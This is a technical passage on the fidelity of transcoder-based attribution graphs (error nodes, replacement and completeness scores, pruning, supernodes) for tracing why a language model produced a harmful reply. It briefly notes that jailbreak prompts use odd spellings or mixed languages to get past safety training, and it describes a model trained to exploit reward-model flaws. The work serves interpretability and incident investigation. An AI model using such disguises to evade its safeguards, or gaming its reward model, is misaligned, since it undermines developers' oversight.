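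Other 2026 results are in a similar range. Draye and colleagues report explained variance of about 0.7 to 0.8 (an FVU of 20% to 30%) for CLTs of GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Neuronpedia announced that *circuit-tracer* supports a set of transcoders from Meta, which keep a fixed number of features active. Transcoder coverage is poorest for mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small networks and use only a few of them for each token. Most open frontier models have this design. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against using transcoders on mixture-of-experts models for practical purposes, because a transcoder would need far more features than the already very large number of neurons.

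Results for whole replacement models are scarcer. The best-known result is that the replacement for Anthropic's research model predicts the same top token as the original 50% of the time, a figure still cited in the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026). Ameisen and colleagues drew the test prompts at random from an open collection of text, then kept only those where the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. They wanted to leave out "boring" tokens, such as the second half of a word that could end in only one way.

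This selection removes easy cases, so the match rate on all text is probably above 50%. It also removes every case where the original's top token differed from the token in the text. A harmful reply may contain both kinds of token, such as a low-probability "Certainly" followed by words that are almost certain. The 50% is therefore not an estimate of the chance that the replacement model will reproduce a given harmful token. The figure also applies to the research model, not Haiku, whose larger reconstruction error gives no reason to expect a higher match rate.

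### Why a harmful prompt may fare worse than the average

Zhuo and colleagues tested their CLT on text from the same sources as its training data, which is normal practice. The average error on such text can be low even when the error on unusual input is very large. Suppose the FVU is 20% on ordinary tokens and 90% on the 2% of tokens that are unusual, with equal variance in both groups. The average is then 21.4%, barely above the 20% for ordinary tokens. If a harmful prompt consists mostly of unusual tokens, the published average gives almost no information about the error on that prompt.

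Prompts that get around safety training are often deliberately unusual, with odd spellings, invented formats or mixed languages. Ameisen and colleagues warn that even a CLT with no error on its training data could have learned a different function from the original model's, and could fail on text unlike that data. They found large errors on a disguised request for malware, where almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes.

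The average can also overstate how reliable features for rare concepts are. Zhuo and colleagues tested a design that chooses active features by comparing all the tokens in a training batch. An investigator studying one prompt has no such batch, so the transcoder has to use a fixed threshold for each feature. This change raised the FVU from 26.98% to 29.04% because the thresholds were too high, especially for rare features. A feature for a specific kind of harm is likely to be rare in general text, so a transcoder of this type might leave it inactive when it matters.

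The published averages exclude some token positions. Zhuo and colleagues discarded tokens with extremely large activations, nearly all of them the first token of a text, in both training and testing. Shabalin and Piotrowski left the first two positions out of their tests. The prompt in an incident still includes those positions, and an uncorrected replacement model has to process them.

A further mismatch arises when the harmful output came from a chat model but the transcoder was made for the base model, the version before the developer trains it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The transcoder's training text may have contained no conversations, so its features may not cover what happens in them. The later training also changes the weights of the MLP layers, so the transcoder imitates layers that differ from the chat model's. Including conversations in the training text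 addresses only the first problem. The ByteDance CLT, for example, had reasoning and instruction-following examples in its training text, but it was trained on the base model's activations.

Lindsey and colleagues found very few refusal features in dictionaries (sets of features) trained only on pretraining data. Their explanation is that a model learns about many separate kinds of harm during pretraining, and that later training connects these to more general features for harmful requests, which then trigger a refusal. A base-model transcoder might therefore have features for dangerous chemicals and for hacking but none for harmful requests in general. If an investigator used it to trace a harmful reply, the model's representation of the request as harmful might appear only in the graph's error nodes. The investigator, seeing no refusal features, could wrongly conclude that the model had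 no such representation.

Training only on pretraining data does not always have this effect. Lindsey and colleagues also examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. They trained a CLT for this model using only pretraining text, including invented documents about those flaws. One feature that was active on mentions of the flaws was also active in all 100 test conversations, although the CLT's training data contained no conversations. Without the conversation format, it was active in only 1 of the same 100 texts. Inhibiting this and related features reduced the probability of one of the model's quirks from about 48% to 12%.

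The likely difference is that the pretraining text discussed the flaws explicitly, so the CLT could learn a feature for them, but contained few examples of an assistant refusing. The CLT was also trained on the fine-tuned model's activations. The result shows that a transcoder can sometimes work on unfamiliar text, but not that it can work after the model's weights change.

### Measuring fidelity on the incident's own text

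Before measuring the match, the investigator should check that the transcoder is set up as its makers intended. The open transcoder that Shabalin and Piotrowski used for a Llama model was released without a description of how it selects active features. With one selection setting, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was 15%, and with another it was 99%. A quick run on ordinary text should give roughly the published error. If it doesn't, the settings are probably wrong.

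These measurements should compare the replacement model with the original model's activations at full precision, because compressing stored activations adds error. The compression that Draye and colleagues use introduces an error of 12.5% by itself.

Building the graph already yields the true and the imitated output of every MLP layer at every position. From these, the investigator can calculate the error at layer $\ell$ and position $t$:

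$$e_{\ell,t} = \frac{\|y^\ell_t - \hat{y}^\ell_t\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\left[\|y^\ell - \bar{y}^\ell\|^2\right]}$$

with the denominator taken from a large sample of ordinary text. On that sample, the average of $e_{\ell,t}$ over positions is the layer's FVU, so the values for the incident are directly comparable with the normal level. A position with an unusually large output can have a high $e_{\ell,t}$ even if the imitation is good in proportion, so it helps to compute the error relative to $\|y^\ell_t\|^2$ as well.

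The result is a table with a row for each layer and a column for each token, which shows where the transcoder fails. Errors matter most at the words that reveal the harm, at the target position, and at the tokens between the request and the reply. Lindsey and colleagues often found features for harmful requests active on the line breaks just before the assistant's turn, so a large error there could hide whether the model recognized the request as harmful. It also helps to record the number of active features at each position, because a sharp drop suggests that the transcoder has no features for that text. Transcoders with a fixed number of active features cannot show such a drop.

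Two comparison texts help to find the cause of a high error: ordinary prose, and a harmless conversation in the same format and of similar length. If the error is already high for the harmless conversation, the likely cause is the chat format or the difference between the base and chat models. If it is high only for the incident, the cause is more likely the unusual wording or the subject.

The last test is to run the replacement model without corrections on the same text and examine its prediction at the target position. The investigator records the harmful token's probability and rank, and the difference between its logit and the refusing token's, then compares these with the original model's values. The test is demanding because errors can compound from layer to layer, and Ameisen and colleagues note that a single error anywhere can ruin the result. If the harmful token keeps most of its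 probability, the features and attention heads are sufficient to produce it without the corrections.

If the harmful token loses its probability in the replacement model, the features alone do not account for the output, though the graph may still describe part of the process correctly. The investigator can then look for the source of the loss by replacing only a few of the original model's MLP layers at a time. If the token loses its probability only when layers 15 to 19 are replaced, for example, explanations that run through those layers are the least trustworthy.

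A match on the harmful token can also be misleading. A replacement model with few refusal features might comply with almost any request, and would then reproduce a harmful "Certainly" even if it had not captured what went wrong in this case. To rule this out, the investigator should run the replacement model on a similar request that the original model refuses. The match counts as evidence only if the replacement model refuses that request too.

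## Error nodes and the scores that count them

Running the replacement model without corrections shows whether the features can produce the harmful token on their own. An attribution graph can be built even if they can't, because it keeps the corrections as error nodes. Two scores, replacement and completeness, measure how heavily a graph relies on these nodes. Readers can easily misread both scores if they don't know how the corrections enter the graph.

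### Building the local replacement model

The local replacement model keeps the attention patterns and normalization factors from the original model's run on the prompt, and adds an error term to correct the output of every transcoder. To calculate the error terms, the investigator applies the transcoders to the MLP inputs recorded in that run. If $y$ is an MLP layer's true output at one token and $\hat{y}$ is the transcoders' approximation of it, the error is $e = y - \hat{y}$, and the layer's replacement outputs $\hat{y} + e$.

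Suppose a model represents each token with only two numbers, an MLP layer's true output is (4, 2), and the transcoder's imitation is (3, 2.5). The error is (1, −0.5), and adding it to the imitation gives the true output, (4, 2).

The match carries over from layer to layer. Both networks start from the same embeddings, and the first attention layer uses the recorded pattern, so it adds the same vectors in both. The first MLP layer therefore receives the same input, the same features become active, and the imitation plus the error equals the true output. The second layer then starts from the same residual stream, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer, up to the logits. Since $\hat{y} + (y - \hat{y}) = y$ for any $\hat{y}$, the match would hold even if the decoder vectors were randomly shuffled, so it is no evidence for the graph.

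Ameisen and colleagues add the errors as constants. In the original model, a change in an early layer can alter the whole output of a later MLP layer, including the part that the transcoder misses. In the local replacement model, only the part that the transcoder imitates changes and the error stays fixed, so the two networks may respond differently to the same change.

An attribution graph has one error node for each MLP layer at each token. For a 36-layer model and a 50-token prompt, that makes 1,800 error nodes, compared with 18,000 feature nodes if 360 features are active per token across all layers. Each error node is a single vector containing everything the transcoder missed at that layer and token, so it may mix several unrelated concepts.

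### Edge weights

An edge weight is the amount that one node directly adds to another node's input. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$, it is the activation of $s$ multiplied by the effect of one unit of that activation. Ameisen and colleagues give the formula for CLTs, here with $E$ for the edge weight:

$$E_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \leq \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J_{c_s,\ell \to c_t,\ell_t}\, W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$$

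Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source, $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the two features' layers, and $c_s$ and $c_t$ are their token positions. The decoder vector $W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$ is what the source writes at layer $\ell$, and the encoder vector $W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$ is the direction the target reads. The matrix $J$ describes how the residual stream and attention heads carry information from the source to the target. With PLTs the sum has only one term, because a feature writes only at its own layer.

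$J$ is a sum over every route from the source to the target. At each layer, a route either stays in the residual stream or passes through an attention head, which multiplies the information by the recorded attention weight and applies the head's linear transformation. For example, if a source with activation 3 raises the target's input by 0.2 per unit through the residual stream, the edge weight is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. If the target is instead at a later token and one head carries the information there, with an attention weight of 0.5 and an effect of 0.4 per unit after its transformation, the edge weight is 3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.

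For an edge that starts at an error node, the error vector takes the place of the activation and decoder vectors:

$$E_{e \to t} = e^{T} J_{c_e,\ell_e \to c_t,\ell_t}\, W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$$

An error's effect on a feature depends on the error's direction as well as its size. Even a large error has no effect if it is at right angles to every direction the feature reads, and a small one can activate the feature if it points along those directions. The table of reconstruction errors by layer and token shows where the transcoder is inaccurate, but the graph's edges are needed to see which inaccuracies affect the output.

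Because the local replacement model is linear between features, a feature's total input before the threshold is the sum of the edges into it, plus any constants from bias terms in the transcoders or the original model. A feature with a total input of 2.0 might receive 1.0 from another feature, 0.4 from the prompt's embeddings and 0.6 from error nodes.

As Hanna and colleagues explain, one backward pass from a target gives the direct effects of all earlier nodes on it. The amount of computation therefore grows with the number of active features. To reduce it, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes start from the output and compute the inputs of the most influential features first. Features whose inputs they have not yet computed count as errors, so stopping early can make a graph look less complete than it could be with the same transcoders.

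### What error nodes contain

Analysts cannot name error nodes the way they name features. Ameisen and colleagues call the missing part of the computation "dark matter" and attribute it partly to dictionaries too small to have a feature for every concept the model represents.

Error can also have causes other than a missing feature. The transcoder designs that Zhuo and colleagues tested keep a limited number of features, so a relevant one can fall just below the cutoff and leave its contribution in the error. They also note that an older type of sparsity penalty shrinks the activations of the features it keeps. A transcoder trained with that penalty would leave part of an active feature's effect in the error node. A feature may also be active when it should not be, and the error then has to cancel its output.

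Engels and colleagues found that only about half of a sparse autoencoder's error could be predicted linearly from its input. They suggested that the predictable half contains features the autoencoder has not yet learned, and that the autoencoder itself introduces the rest. If something similar holds for transcoders, larger dictionaries would shrink the errors but not eliminate them.

Other evidence comes from sparse feature circuits, an older kind of graph that Marks and colleagues built from sparse autoencoders. In one task, the model had to choose a verb form that agrees with a distant subject, as in "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb has to be plural. When they removed error nodes by replacing them with average values, the model did much worse on the task.

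This result could mean that the errors contain information the model needs, or only that removing them gives later layers inputs unlike any they normally receive. Replacing error values from a plural sentence with those from the matching singular sentence moves the model toward the singular verb, so at least some error nodes contain information about the subject. Unusual inputs may still account for part of the damage caused by removing the errors.

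The result does not transfer directly to transcoder graphs, which have only MLP errors. Sparse feature circuits also have error nodes for attention outputs and the residual stream, and removing the residual stream errors did by far the most damage. An error in the residual stream can affect everything that earlier layers have contributed, while an MLP error affects only what one layer adds. Removing the error nodes from a transcoder graph of a harmful output is a closer test, and researchers have done this for a jailbreak.

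Error nodes matter most when they lie between the words of a request and the features that explain the response. For the disguised malware request described earlier, error nodes prevented Ameisen and colleagues from tracing the model's refusal features back to particular words.

An error node's outgoing edges can still hint at what it contains. If the error node on one word mainly feeds features for harmful requests, the model probably represents something about that word that the transcoder has no feature for. The investigator can then change the word and check whether those features activate differently.

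### Influence

Edge weights describe direct effects only. To find out how much a node matters through every path, Ameisen and colleagues first drop the signs of the edge weights and scale the inputs of each node so that they sum to 1:

$$A_{t,s} = \frac{|E_{s \to t}|}{\sum_{s'} |E_{s' \to t}|}$$

For the feature with inputs of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.6, this gives shares of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. The matrix $A^2$ contains the total strength of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, $A^3$ the total for three-step paths, and so on. Influence is the sum over all lengths:

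$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The series ends after finitely many terms because the graph has no loops.

Take a small graph with an output Y and two features, F1 and F2. Each row shows where a node gets its input:

| Node | From F1 | From F2 | From the prompt | From error nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| F1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| F2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

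There are four two-step paths from a prompt or error node to Y. Two go through F1 and have strengths of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 from the prompt and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 from error nodes. The other two go through F2, with strengths of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. F2 also influences Y through F1, with a strength of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Adding up the paths by length gives the influence of each node on Y:

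| Influence on Y | F1 | F2 | Prompt | Error nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ($A$) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Two steps ($A^2$) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Three steps ($A^3$) | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Total ($B$) | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

F2 directly supplies a small share of Y's input, but its total influence is nearly as large as F1's. If a graph has several output nodes, the calculation averages their rows of $B$, weighted by the tokens' probabilities.

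### The replacement and completeness scores

Every path that leads back from the output ends at either a prompt token or an error node, because these are the only nodes without inputs. The replacement score is the share that ends at prompt tokens:

$$\text{Replacement} = \sum_{p \,\in\, \text{prompt tokens}} B_{Y,p}$$

In the example it is 0.52, and the other 0.48 of the influence traces back to error nodes. This part of the computation also began with the prompt in the original model, but the graph does not show how the prompt led to it.

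The completeness score measures how much of each node's immediate input comes from something other than an error node. Call this fraction $f_v$ for node $v$. Zhuo and colleagues average it over the features and the output, weighting each feature by its influence and the output by 1:

$$\text{Completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{Y,v}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{Y,v}}, \qquad \text{with } B_{Y,Y} \text{ set to } 1$$

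| Node | Weight | Fraction not from error nodes | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| F2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Total | 2.1 | | 1.62 |

Completeness is 1.62 / 2.1 = 0.77, well above the replacement score of 0.52.

This average leaves out the prompt tokens and error nodes, since they have no inputs to explain. If a program included them and treated them as fully explained, they would add 0.52 + 0.48 = 1 to both totals, and completeness would rise to 2.62 / 3.1 = 0.85 without the graph being any better. The score therefore depends on how the software computes the average, which is worth checking before quoting it. According to the documentation by Hanna and colleagues, the influence code in the *circuit-tracer* package is in `graph.py`.

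To see why the two scores differ, imagine starting at Y and stepping backward through the graph at random, choosing each input with a probability equal to its share. The replacement score is the probability of reaching the prompt without landing on an error node. The completeness score is the fraction of all steps that do not land on an error node. Since each walk can land on an error node only once, the scores satisfy

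$$1 - \text{Completeness} = \frac{1 - \text{Replacement}}{N}$$

where $N$ is the average number of steps in a walk. In the example $N$ is 2.1, and 0.48 / 2.1 = 0.23, which is 1 minus the completeness score.

Errors enter at every step, so longer paths lose more. Suppose a graph is a single chain in which every node gets 90% of its input from the previous node and 10% from an error node. Its completeness is 0.90 at any length, but its replacement score falls quickly:

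| Steps from the output to the prompt | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

An output that took several steps of reasoning will tend to have a lower replacement score than one the model mostly copied from the prompt, even if the transcoders are equally accurate on both. The investigator should report both the replacement score and the completeness score. A high completeness score with a low replacement score indicates small errors spread along long paths. When both are low, large errors are affecting important nodes directly.

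### Published scores on ordinary prompts

Ameisen and colleagues compared two graphs of the same prompt, which their research model completed with the word "telephone". One used a CLT and the other used PLTs, with 10 million features each:

| Transcoders | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| PLTs | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Error nodes supplied about a fifth of the typical node's input in both graphs, but far less of the influence in the PLT graph could be traced back to the prompt. If the scores follow the formulas above, the average path had about two steps in the CLT graph and nearly three in the PLT graph. One prompt isn't enough to establish a general difference, but CLTs also scored better on average across a larger set of prompts that Ameisen and colleagues tested. Switching from PLTs to a CLT improved the scores more than any other change. Adding features also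 improved them, but by less and less.

Draye and colleagues report a completeness of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 for their CLTs of GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They tried training a CLT to maximize the replacement score directly, but the results were noisy and unstable, so they kept minimizing reconstruction error as a proxy for it.

Zhuo and colleagues provide a fairer test of transcoder designs, because they scored four CLTs of the same model on the same 100 prompts:

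| CLT design | Active features per token | FVU | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.04% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 | 0.894 |

The design with the lowest fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) also had the best graph scores, but JumpReLU, which had the worst reconstruction, had the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to JumpReLU's larger number of active features, which gives influence more paths through the graph. A graph can therefore score better while leaving an analyst more nodes to interpret.

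The table also shows that graph scores can look much better than the reconstruction behind them. The JumpReLU CLT left about a third of the variance unexplained, but error nodes supplied only about a tenth of the input to important nodes. One likely reason is that each feature reads a single direction, while the error is spread over many directions. Another is that some of each node's input comes straight from the embeddings, which have no reconstruction error.

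The prompts were more favorable than many incidents would be. Zhuo and colleagues kept a prompt only if the model's most likely next token was correct, had a probability below about 82%, did not appear earlier in the prompt, and made up less than one in 10,000 tokens of the training text. This excludes very common words, such as the "I" that opens many refusals, and any sampled token that was not the most likely one. By comparison, Zenity Labs' two harmful requests had replacement scores of only about a third.

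Ranking these projects by their scores would be a mistake. The CLT graph for "telephone" and the average Cross-Layer TopK graph have almost the same replacement score, 0.61 and 0.617, but their completeness scores are 0.80 and 0.90. If both teams used the same formula, the difference implies that paths in the Cross-Layer TopK graphs were about twice as long, with errors half as large at each step. The two projects also used different original models and prompts.

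The choice of target also affects the scores. Zhuo and colleagues score only the most likely token, whereas *circuit-tracer* averages over up to ten tokens by default. For an incident, the harmful token should be the only target, both when building the graph and when scoring it.

Pruning, which removes less important nodes from the graph, lowers the scores if the removed nodes then count as errors. The treatment of negative edges can also change a score. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting these edges to zero instead of taking their absolute values. If a node receives +5 from a feature and −3 from an error node, the fraction that doesn't come from error nodes is 5/8, or 0.63, with absolute values, but 1 if negative edges are set to zero.

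A useful comparison therefore changes only the prompt. The investigator can use the same transcoders, software and settings to score the incident and a harmless conversation of similar length. Ameisen and colleagues similarly use the scores to find prompts on which their method performs poorly, and do not treat them as quantities to maximize.

### What a score of 0.61 does not mean

A replacement score of 0.61 means that 61% of the influence on the output, measured with absolute and normalized edge weights, traces back to prompt tokens through features and fixed attention. It does not mean that the graph explains 61% of the harmful token's probability. Suppose the token has a logit of 10, of which 6 comes from features that trace fully to the prompt and 4 comes from error nodes. The replacement score is 0.6. If the only alternative is a refusing token whose logit does not depend on errors,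 the effect of removing the error nodes varies with that logit:

| Logit of the refusing token | Harmful token's probability | Probability without error nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 88% | 12% |
| 1 | 99.99% | 99.3% |

The score is the same in both cases. Without the part that the graph leaves unexplained, the model would usually have refused in the first case, but that part made almost no difference in the second.

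The score of 0.61 is also not the share of the cause that the graph explains. Much of the influence may come from features that are active before any reply, while an error node supplies the small difference that made the model comply. Even with a contrastive target, the score measures a share of path strength. The calculation ignores signs, so features that make the harmful token less likely also raise the score, and a graph could reach 0.61 largely by tracing why the model nearly refused.

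The prompt tokens also include any part of the reply that comes before the target. Since the score is a sum over tokens, the investigator can report these contributions separately. For example, a score of 0.61 might include 0.45 from the model's own earlier words and only 0.16 from the user's request.

Absolute values can hide cancellation. Suppose a feature receives +10 and −9.9 from two other features and +1 from an error node. The absolute values total 20.9, so the error node's share is under 5% and the feature looks almost fully explained. But the two large inputs nearly cancel, and the error node supplies 91% of the net input of 1.1. If the feature's threshold is 0.5, it would be inactive without the error. Errors can also cancel each other. Two error nodes that add +5 and −5 to the same feature have no net effect on it, but together they lower the score.

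The investigator should look at the signed inputs of the most important features as well as the scores. Listing the most influential error nodes also helps. A score of 0.61 is more worrying if most of the remaining 0.39 comes from a few error nodes on the words that reveal the harm than if it is spread thinly over the whole prompt.

The scores do not depend on whether anyone understands the features. A graph with every neuron of the original model as a node, and no transcoders, would have no reconstruction error, and both scores would be 1. But its nodes would still be polysemantic and hard to interpret.

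Transcoder features are easier to name, but the names can be wrong. When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition, they could check every feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and they found many mistakes in labels they had based on text examples alone. One feature they had labeled as representing sums ending in 5 in general actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Correcting such a label doesn't change any edge weights, so the scores stay the same. Ameisen and colleagues expect labeling to be even harder for refusal features, which come in dozens of gradations and can't be checked against anything like an addition table.

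## Pruning the graph and grouping its features

Even a graph with high scores is too large to read, so an analyst prunes the least influential nodes and edges, then groups the remaining features into a few labeled boxes in a diagram. Both steps discard part of the explanation. Researchers often report how much is lost in pruning, but rarely how much is lost in grouping.

### How pruning works

The algorithm of Ameisen and colleagues removes nodes before edges. It ranks the nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the highest-ranked ones, up to 80% of the total influence. In the small worked graph with output Y, the influences were 0.60 for F1, 0.52 for the prompt, 0.50 for F2 and 0.48 for the error nodes, for a total of 2.10. If the prompt counts as one node, it and F1 hold 53% of the total, so a threshold of 50% would remove F2, while a threshold of 80% would keep it.

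The edge step scores each edge by multiplying its share of the target's input by the target's influence. The edge from F2 to F1, for example, supplies half of F1's input and scores 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30. The algorithm keeps the top-scoring edges that together make up 98% of the total score. It recalculates the shares after removing nodes, so the 98% refers only to the graph that remains after the node step.

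With these settings, the number of nodes typically falls by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by about 500, though both figures depend on the length of the prompt. Most of the reduction in edges comes from pruning nodes, because a graph with a tenth of the nodes has only about a hundredth of the possible edges. Pruning edges accounts for the remaining factor of roughly five.

Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary and chose them by hand to preserve the important paths while keeping the graph small enough to interpret.

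### What each threshold costs

To measure the cost of pruning, Ameisen and colleagues count the removed nodes as errors and recalculate the scores. They give these results for one prompt, which ends partway through an acronym:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness | Completeness lost per 10 nodes removed since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 | |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 | 0.004 |
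| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 | 0.016 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 | 0.043 |

At a pruning threshold of 0.95, an investigator keeps many weak paths, such as a small contribution from an odd word in the request, but has to work out what more than 200 nodes represent. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 removes 42% of those nodes and reduces completeness only slightly. At the default of 0.8, one person can examine every node, but 30% of the input to important nodes is unexplained. At 0.7, the graph fits on a page, but 42% of that input is unexplained.

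The replacement score falls further because errors compound along a path. If the graph explains 70% of the input at each of two steps, it explains only 0.70 × 0.70 = 49% across both.

The worked graph shows how much can depend on one node. Suppose pruning removes F2 and the input it supplied is counted as error. Y got 20% of its input from F2, so its error share rises from 20% to 40%. F1 got half its input from F2, so its error share rises from 30% to 80%. The only remaining path from the prompt to Y runs through F1 and has a strength of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12.

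| | Nothing removed | F2 removed | F1 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Completeness | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

F1 has more influence on the output than F2, but removing F2 lowers the replacement score more. The drop equals the node's influence on the output multiplied by the share of the node's input that traces back to the prompt. This is 0.50 × 0.8 = 0.40 for F2 and 0.60 × 0.6 = 0.36 for F1. Early features tend to have few error nodes between them and the prompt, and they can feed many later features. Nodes are ranked only by their influence on the output, so pruning can discard an early feature that connects much of the graph to the prompt.

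These figures are correct only if the software counts removed nodes as errors. If it instead dropped F2 and the error nodes and rescaled the remaining inputs to sum to 1, the graph would be a single chain from the prompt through F1 to Y, and both scores would be 1.

The error added by pruning also needs to be measured for other kinds of model. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies two-step pruning to attribution graphs for a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators. It reports about 2.4 times fewer nodes and 10 times fewer edges, with about 4 percentage points more error.

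### Different settings give different graphs

Hanna and Ameisen kept the thresholds of 80% and 98% in their study of planning, but Hanna and colleagues' example code for *circuit-tracer* keeps 95% of edge influence. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) used 85% for graphs they generated through Neuronpedia.

The same threshold can also produce graphs of very different sizes. At 0.7, the acronym graph had 27 nodes. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) used the same node threshold on PLT-based graphs of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and kept about 585 features per graph. A threshold is therefore not very informative about a graph without the node count and the scores.

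*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) measured how much the choice of pruning settings changes the result by pruning one graph under several settings and counting how often each edge survived. Parekh varied the node and edge thresholds in opposite directions, because if each setting were just stricter than the last, the edges common to all of them would be those of the strictest. One setting kept fewer nodes but more of their edges (60% and 99%), and another kept more nodes but fewer of their edges (90% and 95%).

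Across nine such settings, two pruned versions of the same graph shared on average only about a third of their combined edges. The edges that survived every setting made up about one-fortieth of the full collection, but they held 81% of the total edge weight for the Gemma model and 89% for a small Llama model.

Parekh also tested the core by copying its nodes' activations from one prompt into another with a different answer. This moved the output toward the first prompt's answer 57% as far as copying every node that survived any setting did, compared with 20% for an equal number of random nodes.

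The comparison adds about 0.2 seconds to building the graph, so there is little reason to skip it. However, Parekh tested only short factual prompts on models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. All the versions also come from the same graph, so if the transcoder misrepresents a step, the mistake can appear at every setting.

### Running only the features that remain

You can test a pruned set of features more directly by running the replacement model with those features alone. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) did this in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, on a task where the model must finish a sentence with the right one of two names. They measured how much of the original model's preference for the right name the selected features restored, on a scale where 0 is the level for a deliberately altered prompt and 1 is full recovery.

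| Features kept per prompt | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 0.43 | 0.55 |

Even 200 features restored only about half of the preference, and the results for Gemma varied widely between prompts. Chen and colleagues chose features by their estimated effect on the output between the normal and altered prompts, so the figures do not directly measure how well the influence-based algorithm works. They do show that a set of features that is large for a readable diagram can still fail to reproduce the behavior.

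One reason is that some features matter only in combination. Suppose a later feature becomes active when its input exceeds 1, and two earlier features supply 0.6 each. Restoring either one alone has no effect, but restoring both activates the later feature. Testing features one at a time would therefore make both look useless. Chen and colleagues raised the scores of features just below the cutoff when they worked well with those already selected. On the name task, 50 features chosen this way performed about as well as 75 chosen without this adjustment.

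### Supernodes

A pruned graph often still contains hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Many of its features have nearly the same role, so analysts group them into supernodes. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the model has to produce the acronym "DAG" for an organization whose name includes the word "Digital". Three features are active on that word, each responding to different spellings and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, and all three features feed the same later nodes, so analysts can group them into one supernode.

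Transcoder features are often narrower than the concept an analyst has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature that promoted "during" covered only some of the contexts, and larger CLTs had narrower features.

Analysts have no fixed rule for forming a supernode. They may group features that are active on similar text, promote similar tokens or have similar edges, depending on what they want to show. Ameisen and colleagues generally want the features in a supernode to reinforce one another and push later nodes in the same direction. They tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

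An edge between two supernodes is a weighted average. For a source group $S$ and a target group $T$,

$$E_{S \to T} = \frac{\sum_{t \in T} x_t \sum_{s \in S} A_{t,s}}{\sum_{t \in T} x_t}$$

where $A_{t,s}$ is the normalized edge weight from feature $s$ to feature $t$, and $x_t$ is the fraction of $t$'s input that comes from outside its own group. Suppose $T$ has two features. One gets all its input from outside the group, including 40% from $S$. The other gets 75% of its input from the first feature and 10% from $S$. The edge is (1 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.1) / 1.25 = 0.34, compared with 0.25 for a plain average. The weighting gives less say to features that mostly repeat what the rest of the group supplies.

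Grouping can hide differences that matter in an investigation. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their own labels, including "harmful request", combine features with specialized roles at different depths of the model. If one such feature detects a dangerous topic and another triggers a refusal, grouping them would hide a failure in the connection between them, which might be why the model complied.

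### From the pruned graph to the published diagram

In the *circuit-tracer* interface that Hanna and colleagues describe, an analyst clicks through the pruned graph, looks at the texts that activate each feature, and pins the nodes that seem important. The pinned nodes appear in a separate pane, where the analyst groups and names them to make the kind of diagram that appears in papers. The diagram's web link records the selected nodes and groups, so anyone given the link can check which features each box contains.

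Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure whether their diagrams are sufficient to explain the output. The diagrams often leave out parts that are necessary but "boring", such as features that mark an addition prompt as a math problem, so a low score would not show whether a diagram had missed anything interesting. They also acknowledge that grouping features manually probably loses information, and leave measuring the loss to future work.

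Leaving out features that look uninteresting is reasonable in a paper about how a model adds numbers, but it is riskier when explaining a harmful output. Features that mark the text as a story, a translation task or the start of an assistant's reply might look uninteresting, yet the format of the request may be why the model complied despite its safety training.

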